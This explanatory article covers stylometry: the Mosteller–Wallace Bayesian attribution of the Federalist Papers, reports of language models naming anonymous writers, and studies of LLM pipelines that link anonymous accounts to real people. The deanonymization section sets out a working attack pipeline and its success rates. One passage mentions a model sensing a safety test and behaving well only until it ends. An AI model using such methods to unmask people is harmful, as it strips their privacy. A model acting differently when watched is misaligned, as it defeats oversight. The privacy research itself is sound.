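# Stylometry, Language Models and the Attribution of Text to People and AI Systems

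## How word counts can identify an author: the Federalist Papers

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, usually to infer who wrote a text. The Polish philosopher Wincenty Lutosławski laid out the basics in 1890, while trying to work out the order in which Plato wrote his dialogues. Scholars have since used it on disputed plays and anonymous novels, and investigators have used it in criminal cases. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now sometimes infer who wrote a passage, and readers increasingly want to know whether a model wrote a passage and, if so, which one. The statistical reasoning is easiest to follow in the older problem of the Federalist Papers, which has two human candidates and a large collection of word counts.

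Authorship attribution means choosing the most likely author of a text from a set of candidates. Verification means deciding whether one particular person wrote a text. Author profiling means inferring a writer's attributes, such as age, sex or native language, without naming the writer. In attribution, the candidate set is closed if it is certain to include the true author, and open if the author may be someone else. With an open set, a method that always picks the best match will sometimes name a person who had nothing to do with the text.

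The Federalist Papers come close to having a closed set of two candidate authors. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote these 85 essays in 1787 and 1788, under the shared pseudonym Publius, to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Hamilton reportedly left a list of who wrote which essays before he died in 1804, but it conflicts with the list Madison supplied for an 1818 edition. Twelve essays (Nos. 49–58, 62 and 63) remained in dispute between the two men. The statisticians Mosteller and Wallace (1963) studied them in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, partly to settle the question and partly to see how Bayesian methods behave on a large body of real data.

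Hamilton and Madison are hard to tell apart. In 1941, Mosteller and Frederick Williams counted sentence lengths and found means of 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison, with nearly the same spread.

### Choosing the words

The historian Douglass Adair found a better clue when he noticed that "while" and "whilst" distinguished Hamilton from Madison quite well. But words that depend on an essay's topic are unsuitable. The rate of "war", for example, ranged from zero to more than 14 per 1,000 words in both men's papers, depending on whether the subject was something like armies or voting. If one man wrote more of the military essays, a disputed paper about armies would resemble his work no matter who wrote it.

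Function words, which are common grammatical words such as "upon" or "by", carry less of this risk because their rate of use depends little on the topic. Writers also choose them without much thought. *The Exact Analysis of Text* (Nerbonne, 2007), an introduction to a reissue of the statisticians' later book, found that most researchers still regarded very frequent words as the most reliable clues. There is no official list of function words, and *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) notes that many studies use the 100 or 200 most frequent words in a collection. However, Mosteller and Wallace found that two kinds of function words, pronouns and auxiliary verbs, were "dangerously contextual".

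Anyone who searches through enough words will find some that separate two authors by luck. In the simpler of their two analyses, Mosteller and Wallace scored each paper by a weighted sum of word rates. Because of this risk, they used only about half of the known papers to pick 20 words and set their weights, and held back the other 48 for calibration. The two authors' average scores were 6.9 standard deviations apart on the first group of papers and 4.5 apart on the held-back papers. "Upon" did slightly better on the held-back papers, whereas a group of more meaningful words, including "innovation" and "language", lost two thirds of its power to discriminate. Some overall drop was expected, but Mosteller and Wallace needed the held-back papers to measure it.

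### From a count to odds

The main analysis used Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. For two candidates it takes a simple form:

final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

The initial odds, or prior odds, express what someone believed about the authorship before counting any words. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed count is if Hamilton wrote the paper than if Madison did. Historians can disagree about the prior odds and still accept the same likelihood ratio. If a reader starts at 999 to 1 for Hamilton and the word counts favor Madison by 10 to 1, the reader ends at about 100 to 1 for Hamilton. If the counts instead favor Madison by a million to 1, the same reader ends at about 1,000 to 1 for Madison.

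To get a likelihood ratio from a count, one needs the probability of each possible count. Almost any word is rare at any given spot in a text, and the usual model for rare events is the Poisson distribution. If an author uses a word μ times per 1,000 words, and a paper is w thousand words long, the probability of exactly x uses is

P(x) = e^(−wμ) · (wμ)^x / x!

Dividing Hamilton's probability by Madison's and taking the logarithm gives

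log likelihood ratio = x · ln(μH / μM) − w · (μH − μM)

Each occurrence of the word adds a fixed amount in favor of the man who uses it more. The last term, which depends on the length of the paper, accounts for the occurrences expected from him.

The best single discriminator that Mosteller and Wallace found was "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per 1,000 words and Madison about once per 6,000. A 2,000-word paper should then contain about six uses if Hamilton wrote it and a third of a use if Madison did. A paper of that length with no "upon" favors Madison by about 289 to 1 (e^5.67, where 5.67 is the difference between the expected counts). Each use multiplies the odds for Hamilton by 18, the ratio of the two rates. Two uses are therefore nearly neutral (18 × 18 / 289 is about 1.1), since two is far too many for a typical Madison paper but also rather few for a Hamilton one.

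The figure of 289 overstates the evidence because it assumes that Hamilton's underlying rate was the same in every essay, but authors' rates vary. When Mosteller and Wallace cut papers into blocks of about 200 words, the Poisson distribution fitted Hamilton's counts of "any" and "upon" rather well but fitted "may" and "his" badly. To account for this, they let the rate vary from one piece of writing to the next according to a gamma distribution, with the counts in each piece following a Poisson distribution at that piece's rate. The resulting counts follow a negative binomial distribution. If the mean count is m, the variance is m(1 + m/κ), compared with m for the Poisson. The dispersion parameter κ is small when an author's rate varies a lot, and as κ grows the distribution approaches the Poisson.

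For Hamilton's "upon" they estimated κ at 4.20. If κ is set to 4 for both men as an illustration, the probability that a paper never uses the word is (1 + m/4)^(−4). This is 0.0256 for Hamilton, or one paper in 39, compared with about one in 400 under the Poisson model. For Madison it is 0.726. The ratio of Madison's probability to Hamilton's falls from 289 to about 28.

| Uses of "upon" in 2,000 words | Odds under the Poisson | Odds under the negative binomial, κ = 4 |
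|---|---|---|
| 0 | 289 to 1, Madison | 28 to 1, Madison |
| 1 | 16 to 1, Madison | 3.6 to 1, Madison |
| 2 | 1.1 to 1, Hamilton | 2.1 to 1, Hamilton |
| 3 | 20 to 1, Hamilton | 17 to 1, Hamilton |
| 6 | 118,000 to 1, Hamilton | 7,900 to 1, Hamilton |

The correction matters most for extreme word counts, where a single word would otherwise dominate the result. In the actual study, the Poisson model gave odds for one of Hamilton's essays about 22,000 times larger than the negative binomial model did. Changing the prior assumptions about word rates, which critics of Bayesian statistics usually worry about, made much less difference.

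### Thirty words together

No single word is enough to identify who wrote a paper, but if words vary independently, their likelihood ratios multiply and the logarithms of those ratios add, so many weak pieces of evidence can combine into strong evidence. Mosteller and Wallace used 30 words in the main analysis. To guard against choosing words that separated Hamilton from Madison only by chance, they moved each word's two estimated rates closer together, rather than holding papers back as they had before. For "also", the observed rates were 0.28 per 1,000 words for Hamilton and 0.70 for Madison, and the analysis used 0.31 and 0.67.

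Words do not vary independently. If two words tend to rise and fall together, treating their counts as separate evidence counts part of that evidence twice. Correlation can also make the total understate the evidence. Nerbonne points out that many later users of the method, now called Naive Bayes, never checked for these effects. Mosteller and Wallace did, and concluded that the log odds should be reduced by about 9 percent. Because the cut applies to the logarithm, it turns odds of a million to one into about 290,000 to one. They recommended a further cut of about 15 percent to allow for an approximation in how they had estimated the rates.

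Mosteller and Wallace first tested their method on 98 papers of known authorship, and the odds from the negative binomial model favored the correct author every time. They then scored the twelve disputed papers. All of them favored Madison, most by odds in the millions. The evidence was weakest for No. 55, where the lowest odds for Madison were 210 to 1, or about 80 to 1 after the corrections. No. 56 was next weakest, at 800 to 1. No. 55 contains few of the rare words that mark either man's writing, and its common words did not help distinguish them. In the simpler weighted-sum analysis, it even leaned slightly toward Hamilton.

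Mosteller and Wallace doubted odds of millions to one because the calculation leaves out what they called "outrageous events", such as a blunder in the computation or one man heavily rewriting the other's draft. Allowing for such events, they thought even thousands to one might be a bit extreme.

Most later analyses agree with them. *From Small to Large Language Models* (Jeong and Rockova, 2025) attributes all twelve papers to Madison using a small statistical model of function words. It also tests embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text, and finds that those from BERT, GPT and Llama models separate the known Hamilton and Madison papers less well. This is probably because embeddings mainly capture meaning, so they place "upon" close to "on", and the choice between those two words helps tell the authors apart. The embeddings came from models released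 between 2018 and 2024, and the result is weak evidence of what a current model can infer when asked directly who wrote a text.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Bayesian Clustering* (2025), however, sorted the essays by their function words without using information about who wrote them, and grouped Nos. 55 and 62 with 43 of Hamilton's. This is not very surprising for No. 55, but No. 62 is harder to explain because it was one of the clearer Madison papers in the 1963 study. Still, sorting by overall similarity is a less direct test of authorship than comparing each paper with two known authors.

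### Rudman's objection

Joseph Rudman, the most persistent critic of these studies, has objected more to their texts than to their statistics. In *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers* (2005), he argued that no study had used a valid text of the essays. The manuscripts are missing, so researchers count words in printed versions that printers and editors may have altered. The essays also contain other people's words, including 334 of Montesquieu's in No. 9. Mosteller and Wallace recorded their rules about what to leave out in a "little book of decisions" that has since disappeared, so nobody can repeat their study exactly. Rudman (2012) added that some of the essays in their Madison sample are not by Madison.

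Unreliable editions can ruin this kind of work. In 1901 a researcher tried to distinguish the playwrights John Fletcher and Philip Massinger by Fletcher's frequent use of "'em", but used an edition of Massinger in which the editor had changed every "'em" to "them".

For the Federalist, though, the damage seems small. Mosteller and Wallace compared their edition with the original newspaper texts and found only two changes of any importance. Hamilton had added a "whilst" to No. 51 while preparing the book edition, and an "upon" had dropped out of No. 58. Reversing the second change, the larger of the two, moved the log odds from 18.0 to 15.2 in Madison's favor, which is still more than a million to one. Levitan and Argamon, in *Fixing the Federalist* (2006), replied to Rudman more directly. They corrected misspellings against a 1788 edition and marked up quotations and footnotes so that they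 could leave them out. A classifier trained on the corrected essays was at best slightly more accurate than one trained on the faulty text, and both gave every disputed paper to Madison. (They counted eleven.)

Rudman's other argument, that many and perhaps all of the twelve papers are collaborations, is harder to answer. Time magazine made a similar suggestion when the statisticians presented their results in 1962, saying that Hamilton might have written the papers and Madison then struck out every "upon". Mosteller and Wallace thought this unlikely, because much of the evidence lies in words like "to", "of" and "by", and Madison would have had to revise enormously to make all their rates match his own. The disputed papers as a group also looked slightly more like Madison's work than their model had forecast for new papers by him, whereas heavy mixing should have made them look less like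 it.

But the model could only compare Hamilton with Madison and had no category for joint work. It also attributed Nos. 18 to 20 to Madison, Nos. 18 and 19 by odds of tens of thousands to one or more, although these three essays are generally accepted as joint work. Large odds for Madison therefore don't rule out some writing by Hamilton. *The Authorship of Federalist 55* (2024), a page on an advocacy website, argues that No. 55 must be joint work because it scored lower than the known joint papers. That does not follow, because a paper with few distinctive words gets a low score whoever wrote it. The evidence is strong that Madison was the main author of the disputed papers, though No. 55 is the least certain. The evidence that he wrote them alone is a good deal weaker.

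### Why the case was favorable

Hamilton and Madison wrote so much alike that Mosteller and Wallace expected most two-author cases to be easier. Otherwise the conditions were unusually good. There were two candidates, with about 94,000 words of known writing by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison, and each disputed paper had 1,100 to 3,000 words. Nearly all the writing was political argument, so differences in genre were not confused with differences between the two men.

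The evidence weakens quickly as the text gets shorter. In a 200-word passage, the absence of "upon" favors Madison by less than 2 to 1. Attribution is also harder with more candidates. If a thousand people are equally likely to have written something, the initial odds against each are 999 to 1, so the word counts must favor one of them by 999 to 1 just to raise that person's probability to 50%. If the true author is not on the list, comparing the listed candidates will still produce a winner, possibly by a wide margin.

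## Truesight: what a language model can infer about a writer from a passage

Mosteller and Wallace had only two candidates and plenty of known writing by each. A language model can sometimes name the writer of a single paragraph without a list of candidates, because its training data already contains a lot of that person's work. People who discuss language models online call this truesight, a term that covers any inference about an author from the text alone, from a rough guess at age or native language to a full name. According to the forum post *Truesight*, the pseudonymous writers janus and Gwern Branwen were among those who used the term. Gwern's bibliography of the subject, the *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory*, dates from October 2023.

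In a 2025 essay, *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, Gwern argues that language models can identify a writer's age, nationality and sex, and can often name a publicly known author "from as little as a paragraph of text".

Author profiling, such as guessing a writer's age, needs only general knowledge of how different groups of people write and what they write about. To name the writer from a passage alone, a model's training data must also include enough of that person's writing, with the name attached. A model may also be able to identify a writer who is absent from its training data if the prompt includes labeled samples of their writing. This is ordinary authorship attribution, and it could expose people who have never published anything but whose emails someone else holds. Most of the trials that attracted attention in 2026 tested only whether a model could name a writer whose work was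 in its training data.

### Why predicting words rewards knowing the writer

Developers train a language model by adjusting it to give a higher probability to whatever token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in a text. The next word depends partly on who is writing. Hamilton used "upon" far more than Madison, so a model reading an unsigned Federalist essay will predict slightly better if it works out from the earlier sentences which man wrote it. *Truesight* argues that a model learns to infer things about authors, without anyone asking it to, because doing so improves its predictions.

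This explains why the ability should exist, but not how far it extends. A full name helps a model predict text better than a description like "Finnish mathematician interested in AI" only if the training data contains enough of that person's writing. Models should therefore be able to profile almost anyone, but name mainly people who have written a lot in public.

### Profiling

In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models can infer a person's age, location and occupation from indirect clues in their writing, according to *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026). *Language Models Model Us* (2024) found that even gpt-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4, could accurately infer demographic facts about people from their essays. *Truesight* cites work by Wen and colleagues in which models did better than humans at this kind of task.

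Researchers call the task attribute inference, and *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines it formally. An attacker puts a person's text into a prompt and has the model guess each of a set of attributes. The score for that person is the number of correct guesses, and the attacker looks for the model and prompt with the highest average score. The definition does not separate style from content, and a complaint about a particular tram line reveals the writer's city however it is written. A high score is therefore good evidence of a privacy risk but poor evidence that the model used the writer's style.

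Text that an AI assistant writes for someone can also reveal facts about that person. *InferPriv* (October 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether the recipient of an assistant's message can infer sensitive facts about the user. For example, if an assistant asks a hotel for a refrigerator to store medicine, the hotel can infer something about the user's health.

### Trials with named writers

In an early test of whether a language model could name a writer, janus used the base version of GPT-4, which was trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. janus pasted in a comment from LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, added the words "comment by", and looked at the probabilities for the next token. The model gave Gwern a probability of about 92% when the comment was Gwern's, but gave the AI researcher Beth Barnes about 6% for her comment on the same post.

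The 6% is more impressive than it looks because it was about 1,100 times the probability that the model gave Barnes after reading Gwern's comment. Gwern's own comment raised his probability only about 35-fold, because the model already gave him 2 or 3 percent after reading hers. He was an easy case because he had posted more than 11,000 comments on the forum. The model also inferred the forum from the content. The prompt never mentioned LessWrong, but the model gave much probability only to people who commented there.

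In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper tested Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model, on her unpublished writing. She described the results in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument. The model identified her from 125 words of a political column, which did not surprise her much because she has published many of them. It also identified her from kinds of writing she had never published.

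| Piper's text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column draft, 125 words | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K.J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | not reported |

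Jeff Kaufman, a blogger, then tested the models on three of his unpublished paragraphs, about giving up dairy, a family gathering and the fans at a dance. Opus 4.7 named him every time, and so did the ChatGPT and Gemini models he tried. But none identified him from four of his college application drafts from 2003, although these were longer (332 to 602 words).

Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who gave Opus 4.7 smaller and smaller passages of her writing to see how much it needed to identify her. It needed 1,441 words of a romance novel she had started almost 20 years earlier and 1,132 words of a more recent science fiction novel. As few as 124 words of a eulogy she gave for her mother were enough, even though she had removed the most specific biographical details.

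### Other explanations for a correct guess

A model can rule out most candidate authors from topic and background alone. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Olli Järviniemi ran the same prompt 30 times with two short messages he had written to friends. The messages mentioned Finns and experiments on Claude. Opus 4.7 named him 12 times, Kaj Sotala, another Finn who writes on LessWrong, 17 times, and "Oliver Järviniemi" once. The model reliably found a very small group of candidates but often picked the wrong one.

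Models also guess some names more readily than others, regardless of the text. When Järviniemi gave Opus 4.7 a single sentence about a topic that came up in a discussion with his mother, and insisted on a name, the most common answer seemed to be the blogger Scott Alexander. That sentence contains almost no evidence about its author, so the answer mostly reflects the model's prior odds. If Scott Alexander had run this test, the model would have appeared to identify him from one sentence. One reader of The Argument suspected that the model named Piper correctly for a similar reason, because she is known for asking models to guess authors. This can't be the whole explanation, since the same model named Kaufman and McArdle from their texts.

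Information about the user can also reach the model from outside the passage. Another of Piper's readers could not reproduce her result at first, and noticed that most of the wrong guesses were writers listed in his saved preferences. After he deleted the preferences, Opus 4.7 repeatedly named Piper. Claude's incognito mode does not remove such preferences, and one user found an approximate location in the model's hidden instructions. Piper guarded against this better than most people did. She had no saved information about herself, and she got the same result on a friend's computer and through the API, the interface that programmers use.

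Results can be unstable too. In *Claude knows who you are*, Patrick Stevens (2026), who called himself a very minor internet personality, reported that Opus 4.7 reliably identified him. The next day the model's success rate had fallen from about 90% to 15%, for no reason he could find. Several commenters on his post failed to reproduce the result, and one raised the problem of selective reporting. If a thousand people try this every week and it works for ten, only those ten post about it, claiming that anonymity is over.

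Piper also reported that Opus 4.7 could not name friends of hers who publish little under their real names. It attributed one friend's messages to two other people in the same chat channel, one of them Piper. She took this as a sign that friends pick up each other's habits of style, but shared subjects or a tendency to guess Piper could equally explain it. The model had found the right social circle but named the wrong person, which would be bad for whoever it named.

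### A test on thousands of texts

Selective reporting is much less of a problem when researchers choose the texts in advance and count every answer. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) did this with 18,677 texts. The models saw one text at a time, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. The researchers sent nearly all the queries through an API to keep account information from the models. Every text was either private or posted after late September 2026, so the models were unlikely to have memorized it.

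The largest set consisted of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%. The set had 3,342 reviewers and the prompt didn't list them, so a model could not reach 55% by luck or by repeatedly guessing a few favorite names. The results show that language models can identify well-documented writers from their text.

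What a language model can infer about a writer from a passage depends heavily on how much the person has written in public, or how well known they are. The figures below are for Fable 5.2, on Reddit comments and on short stories and novel excerpts.

| Writer | Share of texts with the right name |
|---|---|
| Reddit user with no activity in that subreddit over the past year | 2% |
| Reddit user with 1–50 posts there | 13% |
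| Reddit user with more than 500 posts there | 69% |
| Fiction author with no profile on the book site Goodreads | 4% |
| Fiction author with 1,000–10,000 ratings there | 50% |
| Fiction author with more than 10,000 ratings there | 100% |

The best predictor of identification that Desai and colleagues found was the model's own rating, from 0 to 3, of how familiar it was with the writer's name. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. This fits Piper's experience with her friends. It also means that the 55% applies to machine learning researchers, who publish a great deal, and is weak evidence about the general public.

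A model's guesses about who wrote a text are more useful if its confidence shows which ones are likely to be right. On the texts from public sources, Fable 5.2 named the right writer only 27% of the time. But it gave a confidence of 25% or higher for about a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right (a share called the precision). Someone who acted only on those answers would name about 22% of all the writers correctly and 3% wrongly. I expect the precision to be lower for a group of people who have written less online, since fewer of the answers would concern writers the model can recognize.

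### Style or content?

These results could come from recognizing a writer's topic rather than their style. Desai and colleagues tested how often a model could identify an author from topic alone, using 34 recent papers on language processing. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords per paper and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers. This rose to 53% when they gave it the title and abstract, and to 76% when they gave it the full text and asked directly who wrote it. Knowing who works on what therefore accounts for a large part of the success. Style could account for the rest, but so could the additional content in a full paper.

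Some content can reveal who wrote a passage. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of public peer reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, compared with 17% of those that didn't. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation.

Desai and colleagues also had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning. For one set of private reviews, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%, which suggests that style mattered a lot there. Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments fell from 17% to 10%. In a set of 34 stories by writers very familiar to Opus 5.5, the model named the correct writer for 32 before the rewriting and for 27 or 28 afterwards. A rewrite can lose details of content and leave traces of style, so these results do not precisely separate the effects of style and content, but both clearly contribute.

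Järviniemi cut sentences from the end of a 500-word text he had written until Opus 4.7 stopped naming him as the author. The model named him in 6 of 12 runs before he removed one awkwardly built sentence about why he felt anxious, and in 0 of 12 after. The sentence contained nothing specific about him, so the model seems to have relied on its style, though 12 runs per version is a small sample.

### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

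Asking the model to explain its inference does not reliably settle the question. When Piper asked, the explanations were often nonsense. Claude's was that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed, which she doubts. ChatGPT's was that her college essay was clearly by someone who would go on to explain complex policy ideas.

A model that explains its answer after naming an author can produce a plausible case for that name without any access to the computation that led to it. Reasoning written before the answer can influence the answer, but it may still leave out whatever made the name come up. A better test is to remove the clue that the model cites and check whether it gives the same name. Opus 4.7 wrote that it recalled Järviniemi writing about the card game Goofspiel, but when he removed the paragraph that revealed the game, the model still named him six times out of six.

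A model's explanation can also be accurate without giving the reason for its guess. Desai and colleagues checked 5,414 factual claims in models' explanations of their guesses about ICML reviews and found outside support for 96% of them, but that doesn't show that the guesses were based on those claims. The explanations do carry some information, since Fable 5.2 was right more often when it pointed to references to earlier research and less often when it pointed to the layout of the review.

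### What prompting cannot reveal

Gwern argues in *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* that all such tests give only a lower bound on what a model can infer: "Sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A model may be unable to put its inferences into words, it may have reasons to deceive the user, or the user may not have asked the right question. He also worries that a model might infer from its prompts that it is being tested for safety, and behave well until the test is over.

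There is good evidence that a model's results depend on how people ask. Fable 5.2 gave Desai and colleagues no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when they used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 when they used the API. When they let the model reason for longer, its accuracy on accounts it knew only slightly rose from 8% to 38%. Stevens reported in *Claude doesn't know who you are* that Opus 4.8 refused far more often than Opus 4.7 and never identified him when it did guess. Another writer found that Opus 4.8 failed on one of his texts and succeeded on another. Opus 4.8 may have lost some of the ability, or its training may have made it less willing to use it, and these tests can't distinguish the two.

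The lower-bound argument applies only to correct guesses that came from the text, so a name that leaked from saved preferences doesn't count. It also doesn't show how much more a model can infer, so it is no reason to believe that models can already identify people who have written very little.

Gwern proposes to get past this by looking inside the model. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Anything it has inferred about the author must be encoded in these numbers, but each number is involved in many different things at once. Researchers can train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. The network must also be able to approximately rebuild the activations from that list. The nonzero entries, called features, are often easier to interpret.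 One might respond to mentions of San Francisco, for example, and Gwern hopes that others would correspond to facts like "using a smartphone".

Nobody has a dataset that labels everything a model could infer about people, so Gwern's plan relies on comparisons instead, much as twin studies measure the influence of genes without identifying them. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Collect texts by one author on many topics, and keep the features that stay active throughout. Gwern calls the result a persona.
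2. Force the model to use author X's persona while it predicts text by author Y. The loss in accuracy measures how much knowing the author was worth.
3. Tell the model Y's age, sex and location, and see how much of the loss this repairs. Whatever remains comes from subtler inferences.
4. Ask the model questions while it uses the persona, such as where it is from, and compare the answers with the facts about the real author.

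Repeating this with shorter and shorter texts could show how much writing each inference needs. The essay is a proposal and reports no results. Its figure of about 0.01 bits per character for the value of knowing the author is only an illustration.

In a loosely related experiment that used only prompting, Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users, giving it only a username and a subreddit, and then asked it who had written the imitations. It named the intended user at least once for 74 of the 166 accounts that it both rated as familiar and could identify from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that it neither rated as familiar nor could identify. So a model can contain usable information about some writers, and Gwern's method might be able to extract it. But a persona would not separate style from favorite subjects, because the features that stay constant across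 a person's writing will include both. The model could also generate a false detail about a persona, such as that it comes from San Diego, just as models generate false reasons for their guesses. Researchers could only find out by checking many such answers against authors whose details they know.

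## Linking anonymous accounts to people at scale

Deanonymization means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous text or account to a real person, or to another account of the same person. A model that names the author of a passage from memory succeeds mainly with people who have published a lot, but deanonymization can reach people the model has never encountered, because the attacker supplies material for comparison or lets the model search the web. An account also offers more evidence than a passage, often hundreds of comments written over several years. But there may be tens of thousands of candidates, and the account's owner may not be among them, so the attacker needs a method that gives no answer when the evidence is weak.

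Researchers judge such attacks by their precision (the share of identifications that are correct) and their recall (the share of identifiable people whom the attacker correctly identifies). An attacker who answers only when very confident will have higher precision but lower recall, so a recall figure means little without the corresponding precision.

Researchers could link accounts long before language models, but they needed structured data. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked anonymous Netflix records to public profiles on the film site IMDb by comparing ratings and dates. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues repeated a version of this with GPT-5, giving it only general instructions in plain English. Given two slightly altered ratings by one person and 1,000 anonymous rating histories, GPT-5 picked the right history 79.2% of the time,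 compared with 56–60% for the 2008 method. With eight ratings, both methods were right about 99% of the time.

### From ratings to ordinary posts

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues showed that language models can link anonymous accounts to people using ordinary posts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and usernames, they gave a description of each user to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for 86 others, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

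The agent did less well on Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 academics and gave five wrong answers. It also identified 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, with one wrong answer. Many of the career posts were about generic software topics and mentioned no employer or project.

These samples are small, and it is hard to tell how much of the work the search engine did. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a system that matches people between two fixed collections of profiles. It has four stages:

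1. **Extract.** A language model condenses each person's posts into a summary of facts such as profession, city and hobbies.
2. **Search.** Software turns the summaries into embeddings and finds the candidates most similar to the target.
3. **Reason.** A language model compares the target with this shortlist and picks the most likely match.
4. **Calibrate.** Each proposed match receives a confidence score, and the attacker keeps only those above a chosen threshold.

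They compared it with an adaptation of the 2008 Netflix method on three tasks. In each task, every target had a match among the candidates.

| Task | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Earlier and later halves of a Reddit history | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |
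| Film comments in different Reddit communities | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |

Most of the gain on the LinkedIn task came from the reasoning stage. At 99% precision, search alone reached only 4.4% recall, compared with 45.1% when reasoning was added. The 45.1% figure is fragile, though. It represents about 445 correct matches among 987 targets, so the threshold depends on four or five wrong matches. Recall was 33.0% in a separate analysis in the same paper, at the same precision and with the same number of candidates. The two analyses agree much better at 90% precision, with recall of 54.2% and 55.2%.

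The film task was harder because the system received only people's opinions of films, and 48% of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for those users and 48.1% for users with ten or more films in common.

Matching gets slowly harder as the number of candidates grows. On the LinkedIn task, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Extrapolating to a million candidates gives about 45% for LinkedIn and about 35% for the Reddit histories, though Lermen and colleagues attach large margins of error to the Reddit figure.

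### What people say and how they say it

The system relies mainly on what people say, including the subjects they discuss, whereas Mosteller and Wallace found topic words a nuisance. A LinkedIn profile is largely a list of jobs and schools, so it contains little prose whose style could be compared with forum comments. The summaries of Reddit histories left out traits such as a sarcastic or informal tone because too many people share them. Such summaries would also be unlikely to preserve how often an author uses "upon".

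*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents an agent that relies much more on style. It measures features such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, punctuation and the number of common function words, and adds a short description of the writing style. It then prompts GPT-4.1 to estimate how likely it is that two texts have the same author. Zhang and Zhang tested the agent on news articles.

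In the easier test, the attacker suspects one journalist and has up to 500 of that person's articles. The agent must pick out the journalist's work from a set in which half the articles are by other people. It scored 0.827 on F1, which combines precision and recall; guessing would score about 0.5 in this test. With ten known articles, the agent scored 0.674. With 500 articles by each suspect, it scored 0.595 when there were three suspects and 0.363 when there were ten.

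In the harder test, the agent was given no suspects and had to find candidates itself. When it searched the web, its list of 20 candidates included the true author for only 1.2% of articles, and it never identified anyone correctly. When it used a prepared database of journalists and their work, the list included the author for 78.1% of articles. The agent then ranked the right person first for 7.8% of articles and in the top three for 15.6%.

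These results are far weaker than those of Lermen and colleagues, but differences other than style and content could explain part of the gap. Zhang and Zhang's agent had to identify an author from a single article, probably edited to fit a newspaper's house style, and it used GPT-4.1, which was already an old model in 2026.

Style also becomes more revealing as posts accumulate. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, cite a Reddit test in which the right author was among the top eight candidates 2% of the time with one comment and 93% of the time with 16. In their own test on 250 Reddit users who had posted about financial hardship, the right account was always in the top eight when eight posts were used. The software they used was trained to recognize authors, and its results may reflect recurring subjects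 as well as style.

### When most accounts have no match

An attacker usually doesn't know whether a target is among the candidates at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how this affects precision:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + π · FMR + (1 − π) · FPIR)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match, and TPR, the true positive rate, is the recall. Among targets with a match, FMR, the false match rate, is the share for whom the attacker picks the wrong candidate. Among targets without a match, FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share for whom the attacker names someone.

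Suppose an attack has 45% recall, never picks the wrong candidate when a match exists, and raises a false alarm for 1% of the people without a match. If 1% of 100,000 targets have a match, the attacker correctly identifies 450 of those 1,000 people. The other 99,000 produce 990 false alarms, so only 450 of the 1,440 identifications are right, a precision of about 31%.

| Share of targets with a match | Precision |
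|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 4% |

An identification is 45 times more likely for someone with a match than for someone without one, but Bayes' rule applies that factor to initial odds of 1 to 99. To reach 90% precision in this example, the attacker would have to cut false alarms to about one in 2,000 people without a match.

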